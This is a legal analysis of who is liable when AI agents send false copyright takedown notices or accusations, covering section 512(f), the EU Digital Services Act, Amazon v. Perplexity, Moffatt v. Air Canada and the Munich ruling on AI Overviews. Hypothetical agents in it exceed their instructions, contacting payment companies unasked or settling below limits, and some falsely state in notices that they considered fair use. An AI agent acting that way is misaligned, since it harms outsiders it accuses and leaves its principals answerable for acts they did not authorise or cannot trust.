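The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents Channel 781, plans to appeal (Gedlu, 2026, *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*). EFF argues that Wangler ignored facts in Channel 781's favour, including that it had used only a little of each recording and that the recordings showed public meetings. EFF is probably right about his analysis, but under *Rossi* liability doesn't depend on its quality.

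Targets of false notices occasionally win lawsuits against the senders. One won at trial in *Alper Automotive v. Day to Day Imports*, and another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, upheld the result. Senders' own statements can also count against them. In *Leszczynski v. Kitchen Cube* (2025), a man who had reported sellers of a measuring cube first said that a lawyer had confirmed his claim, then admitted that they had talked for two minutes. Goldman's *512(f) Claim Sent to Trial (Which Didn’t Happen)* reports that the judge saw very little evidence of a knowing falsehood but let the sellers' claim go to trial, and that the parties settled.

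The *Leszczynski* judge also held that a sender doesn't have to correct a notice when new facts emerge. If the reseller sends his original camera files after the takedown, the operator can apparently ignore them without breaching section 512(f). But if the operator then sends another notice about the same photographs, claiming an honest mistake will be much harder.

Losing can be expensive. One plaintiff had to pay the defence $91,000, according to the headline of one of Goldman's posts. The Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal for small disputes, is a cheaper route and can hear section 512(f) claims for up to $30,000. But the other side can refuse to take part, as Trendacosta (2026) explains in *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges*.

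### The passage on algorithms

The Ninth Circuit briefly seemed to approve of automated notices. In its first *Lenz* opinion, from September 2015, the court wrote that using computer algorithms appeared to be "a valid and good faith middle ground" for handling large amounts of content while still considering fair use. SXSW (2018), in materials for its music conference, reprints the passage. The court gave an example of a program that might be good enough. It would report a video only if:

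- the pictures matched a copyrighted work;
- the sound matched the same work;
- nearly the whole video came from that work.

People could then review whatever the program didn't settle. The court declined to decide the question because Universal hadn't shown that it used such a program.

In March 2016 the court issued an amended opinion without the passage. *“Dancing Baby” Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, lists the other deletions, including statements that an owner's consideration of fair use "need not be searching or intensive" and that a good-faith belief doesn't require investigating the content.

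The order that amended the opinion gave no reason for deleting the passage. The deletion doesn't mean that algorithms are unlawful, but an operator can no longer cite the passage as the court's view. Even if the passage had stayed, its example wouldn't have covered the shoemaker's agent, because a near-complete copy of a film is good evidence of infringement, while a similar photograph of the same boots is very weak evidence.

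In March 2026 a California judge gave operators more reason to worry. Take-Two, which makes the *Grand Theft Auto* games, had sent a notice to PlayerAuctions, a marketplace for virtual items. PlayerAuctions removed the listings, although it said they contained none of Take-Two's copyrighted material. When Take-Two sued, PlayerAuctions brought a claim under section 512(f). It pointed out that the notice didn't mention fair use and alleged that Take-Two had previously treated similar material as fair use.

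The judge let the claim against Take-Two proceed. At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so Take-Two can still show that it considered fair use. Goldman, in *Do DMCA Takedown Notices Need to Expressly Refer to the Lack of Fair Use?*, criticises the reasoning because the law doesn't require a notice to mention fair use and a sender could consider it privately. He adds that senders of automated notices never evaluate fair use, so the ruling could expose all of them to claims. He can't tell whether the ruling is an outlier or a sign that courts are losing patience.

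An operator can instruct a language-model agent to work through the legal factors for fair use before each notice and record its answer. Its analysis might easily be better than Wangler's. But an agent can also state in every notice that the sender considered fair use, even if it did no analysis. Under *Lenz*, that statement doesn't protect the sender if there is evidence that it is false.

### Whose belief counts when nobody looked?

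The notice to the reseller's host states that the complaining party believes in good faith that the photographs infringe, but neither the shoemaker nor anyone at the operator has seen them. In *Disney v. Hotfile* (2013), which the first *Lenz* opinion quotes, a Florida judge knew of no decision on whether a person must review a notice, and noted that the statute doesn't specify how the sender must form the belief or whose knowledge counts. The judge still let a claim against the film studio Warner continue because there was evidence that Warner had deliberately targeted files it had no right to remove.

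The belief that matters could be the shoemaker's, since the operator acts for her. She has never heard of the reseller, so at most she believes that the pages her agent reports usually infringe. Under *Rossi*, that may be enough to protect her, even if she has no good reason to trust the agent. On this view, she is safer if she looks at less, because she is at risk mainly when she knows something that the agent doesn't. For example, the reseller might have used her photographs after she allowed her wholesaler to pass them on to shops. If she knows that her agent will report those shops, she knows that the notices are false.

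The relevant belief could instead be the operator's. Its staff don't know about this page, but they may know how often their agent is wrong. If their sampling shows that 5% of its copyright notices are mistaken, they know that about 50 of every 1,000 notices they send are false. But they don't know which ones, and they believe any single notice has only a 5% chance of being mistaken, well below the "high probability" that wilful blindness requires.

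If the sampling showed that 60% of notices against small resellers were mistaken, and the operator kept sending them without another check, the reseller would have a much stronger case. But an operator that doesn't check a sample won't learn the error rate, so the subjective standard discourages the sampling that would find these mistakes.

A court could also ask what the system's designers believed about the pages it would report. The example in the first *Lenz* opinion suggests this approach, since a program that reports only near-complete copies reflects its designers' sensible belief that such copies usually infringe. Singapore's highest court did something similar in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made by software. It decided what a trader knew by looking at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program.

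The outcome for the reseller would then depend on the agent's rules for comparing photographs. If the agent reports only images that match the shoemaker's own files almost exactly, its designers can honestly believe that it reports copies. If it reports any similar picture of her boots, they must know that it will also report photographs that other sellers took themselves. However, the designers of an agent built on a language model often can't predict what it will do, whereas the programmer in *Quoine* could, because that program always responded to the same input in the same way.

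Finally, a court could find that nobody held the belief. The outcome would then depend on how the court reads section 512(f). Under the *Lenz* majority's reading, the operator may be liable because it claimed a belief that it knew nobody had formed. Under the Department of Justice's reading, liability requires that someone knew the photographs were lawful. Nobody did, so the operator would not be liable.

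| Whose belief counts | The reseller took the photographs himself | The reseller used the shoemaker's photographs with permission |
|---|---|---|
| The client's | She probably isn't liable, because she never knew about him | She may be liable if she knew the agent would report shops that had permission |
| The operator's | It is liable only if its staff thought such notices were probably wrong and avoided checking | It probably isn't liable unless she had told it about the permission |
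| The designers' | It depends on whether they knew the agent couldn't tell a copy from a new picture of the same boots | It depends on whether they knew the agent would ignore permissions |
| Nobody's | *Lenz* points towards liability, the Department of Justice's reading against it | The same |

Looking to the designers seems the best of these approaches, because the operator chose the rules and a court can examine them. It also gives operators a reason to build better checks. But US courts don't appear to have adopted it, and a careful design doesn't help an operator who then ignores evidence that the agent is failing.

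Whichever approach a court takes, an agent's log could supply the direct evidence that Shaffer lacked. If the model wrote "the seller may have taken these himself" and the software filed the notice anyway, the reseller can use the log to show what the system had found. The law doesn't recognise a model as a person with knowledge, so he would still have to connect the finding to the operator. If an operator kept shorter logs to avoid learning of mistakes it already thought likely, that would itself look like wilful blindness.

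### Phishing reports, trademark complaints and state law

Section 512(f) covers only false statements that a person makes "under this section", meaning section 512. The Department of Justice explains that a false claim of infringement counts only if it appears in a takedown notice under that section. A report that the reseller's shop is a phishing site isn't such a notice, and neither is a complaint that he misuses the shoemaker's brand. Section 512(f) therefore didn't apply when BrandShield reported the fan page on itch.io for "fraud and phishing", even if the accusation was false.

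The reseller might instead sue under state law, for example for wrongful interference with his business. Courts often reject such claims over copyright notices because federal law displaces (pre-empts) them. In *Peterson v. Berggren* (September 2026), an artist's notices led Etsy and Shopify to halt a competitor's sales. An Oregon judge let the competitor's section 512(f) claim continue but dismissed the interference claim as pre-empted.

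A Florida judge reached a similar result in *Sutherland v. Wellshow* (October 2025) without relying on pre-emption. The judge held that a sender who exercises a legal right in good faith has a justification for the interference. The claim failed because the target hadn't shown bad faith.

The reseller also cannot count on a court order to stop further notices. In September 2026 a Texas judge held that section 512(f) provides only for damages, although other courts have sometimes ordered senders to stop.

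The reseller may therefore find it easier to sue over a false accusation of phishing than over a false accusation of copying. If the agent falsely accuses him of copying, his only claim may be under section 512(f), which requires him to prove that the sender knew the accusation was false. If it falsely accuses him of phishing, section 512(f) doesn't help him, but it shouldn't block his state-law claims either, and some of those, which the next section covers, may require less proof.

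### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU puts less emphasis on suing the sender and more on how platforms handle notices. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers all illegal content, so one set of rules applies to copyright, trademarks and fraud. Hosting services must let anyone report content electronically. They must make it easy for the notice to include:

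- a sufficiently substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal;
- its exact location, such as a web address;
- the sender's name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The shoemaker's agent would have to explain why it thinks the photographs are copies, which US law doesn't require. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any accusation, so this requirement probably filters out fewer bad notices than it used to. A notice counts as giving the host knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host that doubts the explanation therefore has less reason to remove the reseller's photographs just to be safe.

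If it does remove them, it must normally give him its reasons and say whether it used automated means. Online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, must also let users challenge a decision free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise these appeals, and the platform can't decide them by automated means alone. Small platforms and ordinary web hosts, which don't count as platforms, are exempt from these appeal rules. The reseller would therefore have a right to appeal against a large marketplace's decision but perhaps not against a decision by the company that hosts his site.

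Platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has approved. A trusted flagger must have expertise in finding illegal content, be independent of the platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. It must publish a yearly report on its notices. If it sends many inaccurate notices, the platform must inform the regulator, which can suspend or withdraw its status. Google and Namecheap run their own fast-track programmes, but they choose the members themselves and can expel any of them.

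Platforms must also warn people who often send manifestly unfounded notices and, if they continue, suspend them for a reasonable period. When deciding, platforms must consider the number of such notices, their share of everything the person sent, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. A notice is manifestly unfounded if an ordinary person could see that it is unfounded without any real analysis. Enforcity's reports of pages that didn't exist would probably qualify. The notice against the reseller probably wouldn't, because it looks plausible unless someone checks who took the photographs.

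Under the Act, a platform can suspend a sender for a pattern of bad notices without proving what anyone believed. In that respect, the Act suits AI agents better than section 512(f). But suspension doesn't compensate the reseller, and the Act doesn't give him a claim against the sender, so he would have to rely on his own country's law.

### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including realistic fakes made with AI, without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms built around users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules.

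The person in the image can make the request herself or authorise somebody else, such as an operator, to make it. The request needs a signature, contact details and enough information to find the image. It must also state a good-faith belief that she didn't consent to the image's publication, and include any information that would help the platform confirm this.

These requirements are the main safeguards against false requests, and they are weak. The sender doesn't have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury, and the Act has no equivalent of section 512(f). It doesn't require the platform to notify the person who posted the image, and it provides no counter-notice process. Platforms are protected from claims over lawful images they remove in good faith, but they may face action by the regulator if they keep an unlawful image online.

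Congress had good reason to favour speed, since every hour an image stays online can add copies and viewers. But without a duty to restore lawful images, a mistaken removal may be permanent. An operator can supply some of the missing protection by confirming the client's identity and asking her to sign a statement about each image. It should also give the person who posted the image a way to object.

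### Should the law excuse unreasonable mistakes?

Rights holders defend the subjective standard partly by pointing out that Congress wrote "knowingly" in section 512(f) but used phrases such as "reason to know" elsewhere in copyright law. The Department of Justice considers this difference decisive. It adds that many copyright owners are individual artists, who shouldn't risk paying damages over a sincere claim that a court later finds unreasonable.

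A stricter standard would also apply to people accused in takedown notices, because section 512(f) covers false counter-notices too. *The Truth and the “truthiness” About Knowing Material Misrepresentations* argues that Congress didn't intend to place such a burden on either side. In *Global Brothers v. Golby* (October 2025), a bookseller lost a section 512(f) case over his counter-notice because he had relied only on his suppliers' statements that the books were lawful, which the judge called wilful blindness. The boot reseller, who relies on a wholesaler for his stock, might hesitate to send a counter-notice if an unreasonable mistake were enough to make him liable.

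Critics reply that the two sides aren't in the same position. The law professor Loren points out that no neutral party assesses a notice before the material comes down, and that the safe harbour encourages services to comply automatically. EFF (2020) told Congress that the existing rules hadn't curbed abuse. Goldman, in *In 512(f), the “F” Stands for “Futility”*, thinks a plaintiff has almost no chance of winning while *Rossi* stands. If he is right, a standard that supposedly protects both sides does little for the accused, because few people send counter-notices.

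The critics are more convincing about how section 512(f) works in practice, but the Department of Justice has the better reading of the word "knowingly". Congress could resolve this conflict by keeping the lenient standard for people who send notices themselves and setting a stricter one for companies that send them automatically. Rights holders' longstanding argument that they can't investigate millions of copies by hand is weaker for an operator whose agent can compare two photographs and check their dates for a few cents.

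EFF's appeal would let the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts, require that a sender's belief be reasonable. Even a win for Channel 781 would not resolve the reseller's problem, because Wangler had watched the videos he reported.

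## Who is liable when an agent's action harms an outsider?

Suppose the shoemaker's agent writes to the reseller's payment company, saying the reseller sells counterfeit boots. The company closes his account, and he loses $20,000 in sales before he can open another. Section 512(f) doesn't apply, because the letter isn't a copyright notice. The reseller has to rely on general law and decide whether to sue the shoemaker, the operator, the model developer or the payment company. Courts have barely begun to decide who legally counts as the sender of such a letter.

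### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US appeals court considered a similar problem in August 2026, in a case about shopping. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant that can find and buy products. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

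Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. According to another law firm's note, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the federal law requires Amazon to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what Amazon authorised, and obtained information from it. Amazon must also prove that it lost at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon would probably win, because a customer's permission to use her account didn't count as authorisation from Amazon. The judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off the site for the time being.

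On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order because of how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Her browser carries out those instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried that adopting Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

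The court didn't decide "whether in other contexts, including tort claims, Perplexity can avoid liability" for what the Assistant does. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or defamation, for which a victim can claim compensation.) Amazon may still restrict its customers through its terms of service. Cooley notes that the result could change if a company had more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the website directly. An operator whose own servers log in to a platform and file takedown requests would therefore have a weaker defence than Perplexity had.

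Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Because the August ruling came at a preliminary stage and depended heavily on technical facts, new evidence about those facts could matter a great deal.

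Amazon has also turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". If an agent ignores a platform's terms, the client may therefore be the one who breaks a contract. Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users.

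If an agent is a tool, whoever uses it is responsible for what it does. But it is less clear who was using the agent when it wrote to the reseller's payment company. Perplexity's users told the Assistant to shop on Amazon, but the shoemaker only asked for protection from fake shops. The operator's rules and the model's choices led to the letter.

### Why software isn't a legal agent

The law of agency would answer more of these questions if an employee had written the letter, because a legal agent must agree to act for somebody and software can't. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that the law also disciplines human agents by making them pay when they misbehave. Software has no money, so the threat of having to pay can't discipline it.

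In one example, a client tells a human agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document, and he spends $150. He may have to cover the extra $50 himself. A human agent also implicitly promises outsiders that he has the authority he claims, and they can sue him if he doesn't. These rules give a human agent a reason to follow his instructions and give an outsider a second person to sue, but they do neither when the agent is software.

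An outsider may also have no recourse when software makes a deal without revealing that it acts for someone else. If a human agent did this, the outsider could hold him to the deal personally. Riedl and Desai suggest that a court might hold developers liable for harm if they hide that an AI agent is acting or whom it is acting for.

The operator, however, is usually a company, and a company can be a legal agent. If the shoemaker authorises the company to report fake shops in her name, she may be liable for some of what it says, even though its software is not a legal agent.

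### When the client has to honour a deal

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that made this clear. Air Canada refused the refund.

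In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024. It said Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation and didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer and hadn't taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but few are likely to accept Air Canada's defence.

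This kind of claim belongs to the person who relied on the false statement. The reseller never believed that his boots were fake, but his payment company did, so the company could more easily use the reasoning in *Moffatt* against the operator than he could.

US law covered contracts made by software long before language models existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. The act's official comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it, despite the word "agent". The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts these contracts, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

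Suppose the shoemaker tells her agent to accept no less than $150 from her internet provider for the router, but it settles for $100. If the agent were a person, the provider could rely on apparent authority, the rule that a client must honour a deal beyond her agent's instructions if her own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent could make it. She sent the agent to negotiate, and the provider couldn't have known about her limit, so a court would probably hold her to the $100. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly predicts that courts will treat an agent as the instrument of whoever deploys it and hold the deployer to the orders the agent places.

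The client would have a better chance of escaping the deal if the agent had accepted $1, an amount the provider should have recognised as a mistake. She would also be safer if the agent had said at the start that she must approve any settlement. She may be able to recover the missing $50 from the operator, depending on her contract with it.

### Negligence and foreseeability

The reseller has no contract with the shoemaker or the operator, so he has to sue in tort. To win a negligence claim, he must prove that:

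- the defendant owed him a duty to take care;
- the defendant didn't take reasonable care;
- this failure caused his loss;
- a loss of that kind was foreseeable.

An agent's autonomy makes it hard to prove that the harm was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. It seems unfair to blame a manufacturer for what an autonomous machine does if the manufacturer can't predict it. With an AI agent, the user who wrote the prompt can't predict what it will do either.

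*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that tort law on AI relies on the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee harm. Someone who has ChatGPT draft a contract controls the output and is probably liable for errors in it. If a system makes every decision itself, courts look at what its manufacturer could foresee. When an agent chooses its own steps on a client's behalf, the client has less control and the developer is less able to foresee harm.

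*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that a user can defend themselves by citing general, lawful instructions, while a developer can cite a general-purpose tool. The shoemaker could argue that he only asked somebody to deal with fake shops, and the developer could argue that it only supplied a model that writes letters.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. It cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case in which workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that burned a boy. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the workers' employer was liable.

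On this reasoning, it is enough that the operator could have foreseen that a takedown agent might falsely accuse a lawful seller and lose him business, even if it could not have foreseen a letter to this payment company. The paper adds that published incidents put deployers on notice that agents can exceed their instructions. After the attack on Scott Shambaugh and the itch.io shutdown, a takedown company would find it hard to claim surprise. The argument is weaker against the shoemaker, who bought a service from specialists and may never have heard of either case.

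Even if the harm was foreseeable, the reseller has to show that the operator was careless. An operator that tested the agent, sampled its messages and had a person approve serious accusations may have taken reasonable care and still harmed him. Takedown agents have no settled standard of care yet, so each side would probably call experts to testify about what a sensible operator does.

A bigger obstacle for him may be that courts in the US and Britain are reluctant to make people pay for purely financial losses that they negligently cause to strangers. If the operator's delivery van had hit his stockroom, he could claim for the damaged boots. But the letter damaged nothing he owned, so a court might dismiss his negligence claim even if the operator could easily have foreseen the lost sales.

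### What California's AB 316 changes

Under a California statute, AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The operator therefore can't escape a California claim by saying that the agent wrote the letter on its own initiative. But AB 316 doesn't give the reseller a new claim or excuse him from proving the existing ones. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

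Defendants can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but they can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen its actions, such as writing to payment companies. Courts will find it difficult to separate these defences, because a good lawyer can recast much of the first as the second. AB 316 will probably matter most when several companies built and ran the agent, because none of them can put all the blame on the software.

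### Defamation and the Munich ruling

Defamation fits the reseller's case better because it covers financial loss from a damaged reputation. In the US he generally has to prove that somebody made a false statement of fact about him to another person, that it harmed his reputation, and that the speaker was at least negligent. Many states presume some harm when a statement accuses a person of dishonesty in his business.

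The operator's best defence may be privilege, which in many states protects honest reports to someone with a legitimate interest in them, such as a fraud warning to a payment company. The sender usually loses this protection if they knew the report was false or recklessly ignored the truth. If nobody at the operator read the report, a court again has to decide whose knowledge counts. A letter threatening a lawsuit often has stronger protection if the sender is seriously considering one, so someone a dispute agent falsely accuses of owing money may find it harder to sue over the letter.

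In 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a case over a false statement by ChatGPT. The chatbot had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because it warned users about errors, the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and Walters couldn't show negligence. The reseller's position is stronger on the first two points, because his payment company got no warning and believed the letter.

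A German court was much less forgiving of Google. AI Overviews are summaries that Google's AI writes and displays with search results. In January 2026, searches for a publishing house's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It said the publisher was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. The AI had mixed in information about unrelated companies.

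Under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google argued that this rule applied, that users could check the links, and that the summary had since changed. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) nevertheless held Google directly responsible.

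The court gave three main reasons for holding Google responsible, which PPC Land's *google loses host privilege for ai overviews on three grounds in munich* also sets out. First, the summary used its own words and structure, including advice on what customers should do. Second, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and the article it listed as its first source didn't mention the publisher. Third, if Google weren't responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, because the linked sites had never made those claims. The court added that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

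The court also considered whether Google should have to check a summary only after someone complains. It didn't need to decide, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still hadn't compared the summary with its sources. An operator that ignores the reseller's invoice would be in a similar position.

The court's reasons fit an agent's letter well, because the letter to the payment company is a new statement in the agent's own words, with no human author or linked website as its source. It is less clear which company would be liable under that reasoning. Google both built the AI and offered it to the public, while a takedown operator usually rents its model from a developer. The operator seems more natural to treat as the speaker, since it writes the instructions, chooses the recipients and sends the message.

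The ruling would help the reseller less if he wanted money. Under German law, a court can order somebody to stop making a false statement without finding them at fault, so the Munich judges didn't have to decide what Google could have foreseen. They threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition but awarded no damages. A similar order could stop the operator from repeating its accusation, which might help the reseller open a new account. He would need a further claim to recover his $20,000.

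The ruling may not be final either, since Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal. But Vetrugno points to related decisions from courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm under different branches of German law, and the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice.

### Interference with business

The reseller could also claim that the letter interfered with his business. He would normally have to show that he had a contract or a promising business relationship, that the defendant knew about it and intended to disrupt it, and that the disruption cost him money. If he had no contract, many states also require the defendant's conduct to have been wrongful in some other way, such as fraud or defamation.

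The reseller would struggle to prove intent, because the agent found out which company processed his payments and nobody at the operator knew. But the purpose of reporting a seller to his payment company is to get it to stop serving him. If the operator designed its agent to send such reports, a court could find that it intended that result, even if nobody there knew the reseller's name. If the operator never meant the agent to contact payment companies, the reseller's claim is much weaker.

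### Product liability and the EU's new rules

Under US product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, although a claim over a design defect often requires evidence that a safer design was feasible. *Operational Agency* notes that courts often refuse to treat software as a product because they see it as supplying only information, guidance and ideas. That reasoning seems weak for an agent that sends letters by itself. But even if the agent counts as a product, the reseller probably can't recover lost sales this way, because product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property.

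The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that come from its own updates or from the system's continued learning, even when these change the agent's behaviour after the sale.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

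The directive covers only certain harms to individuals: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes, and it doesn't cover lost sales on their own. Someone who permanently lost family photographs because a defective agent got her account deleted might have a claim, but the reseller wouldn't.

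In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have helped a reseller in the EU. It would have made suing a careless company easier by letting courts presume, in some cases, that the company's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. It could have applied to financial losses if national law covered them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The reseller therefore still depends on his own country's law for claims like this.

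### Who should be liable?

One proposal would make clients liable for their agents as employers are for their employees. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The best argument for extending this rule is that a business shouldn't be able to escape liability by replacing an employee with software. The client also benefits from the agent's work, and the client's name is often the only one the outsider knows.

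The main objection to the employer rule is that the shoemaker has very little control over the agent. Employers can train and supervise their staff, but she can't see how the operator's agent reaches its decisions. The rule also makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee committed, and software can't commit one in the same sense because it owes nobody a duty. A court would have to ask instead whether a person who wrote the same letter would have been at fault. The rule makes more sense for a large company that runs its own agents than for a shoemaker who subscribes to a service.

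*The Agent Economy* (2026) considers making whoever creates or operates an agent fully liable, but objects that they would then control it tightly and limit what it could do. Tighter control may be an advantage for agents that accuse strangers. The paper suggests moving gradually towards insurance, where the insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The reseller would be paid sooner, but an anonymous operator like the one behind the attack on Shambaugh is unlikely to buy a policy.

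A second approach is to hold the operator liable only if it didn't take reasonable care. The operator chooses the confidence threshold, sees the complaints and can add checks, so it can prevent mistakes more cheaply than anyone else. A careful operator can also keep offering a useful service without paying for every error. But the reseller has to prove what went wrong inside someone else's system, and he bears the losses from mistakes that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented.

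Both this rule and one that makes the operator pay for every mistake give the operator a reason to check its agent's notices. Suppose 1% of the notices are wrong and each wrong notice costs its target $1,000, so the average harm is $10 per notice. A $2 check on each notice that catches half the mistakes would prevent an average of $5 in harm. An operator that carelessly skips the check is liable under either rule.

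The remaining harm averages $5 per notice, and the targets bear it if only careless operators are liable. Suppose the operator still makes a $4 profit on each notice after paying for the check. It will keep sending notices despite this harm. If it had to pay for every mistake, it would lose $1 per notice and would have to improve the agent, raise its price or send fewer notices. But it might also drop notices that protect fraud victims, whose savings don't show up in its profits.

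A third group of proposals would hold the developer liable. Shapira and colleagues describe work by legal scholars who would apply product liability to defective designs, or make companies give up profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense. A developer can fix a model's fault for every operator at once, and liability gives it a reason to do so. But the developer doesn't know whether the reseller's boots are genuine, and a model isn't defective just because it can write a persuasive complaint. The case against the developer is stronger when the model invents evidence or ignores an explicit limit, because an operator can't easily prevent either with better instructions.

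*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) discusses a different idea, legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules and principles. Its big advantage is that it could stop the letter from being sent, even when the operator is anonymous, bankrupt or abroad. But Kolt acknowledges that existing law wasn't written with such agents in mind. Section 512(f), for example, excuses honest mistakes, so an agent could comply with it and still report the reseller's photographs. Legal alignment also doesn't compensate anyone the agent harms.

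For commercial takedown services, the operator seems the best party to hold liable, with one change to the ordinary negligence rule. Once the reseller shows that the accusation was false and harmed him, the operator should have to prove that it took care. The operator has the logs, the error rates and the records of who approved what, while the reseller has only the letter and his invoice. The drawback is that some careful operators would have to defend themselves against weak claims.

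### What the reseller can do now

The reseller has to find out who sent the letter before he can sue. If it names only a "Brand Protection Team" and the payment company won't reveal more, he may need a court order to identify the agent's operator.

**The operator** is the best party for the falsely accused man to sue. It ran the agent and sent the false accusation in its own words, so he can sue for defamation, and in California it can't use the agent's autonomy as a defence. Its main defences are privilege and reasonable care, but both are much weaker if it repeated the accusation after receiving his invoice.

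**The shoemaker** is harder to hold liable. People who hire an independent company generally aren't liable for its wrongs, but she may be if the operator defamed the seller while speaking in her name and with her apparent authority. Her risk is much greater if she learns that his boots are genuine and lets the agent continue. If she runs the agent herself, she is also the operator, and he can bring the same claims against her as against a takedown company.

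**The model developer** is probably not liable unless the person accused can show that a fault in the model caused the false accusation. The developer didn't choose the target or send the letter, and product liability law is poorly suited to claims for lost sales.

**The payment company** accepted a false report, but its contract with the reseller probably lets it close accounts it considers risky and limits what he can claim. The law would often protect a web host that removed his shop, too. Section 512 protects good-faith removals after copyright notices. For other removals, US courts have often applied section 230, which shields websites from many claims over users' content. The reseller can ask these companies to reverse their decisions, but he probably can't get compensation from them.

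Contracts between the other parties may then change who bears the cost. Suppose the reseller wins $20,000 from the operator, but the shoemaker's subscription terms require her to cover the operator's losses from claims over requests made on her behalf (an indemnity). She may have to repay the operator, although she had never heard of the reseller. Courts often refuse to enforce an indemnity when the party relying on it deliberately did wrong, but it could cover an unintended error by the agent.

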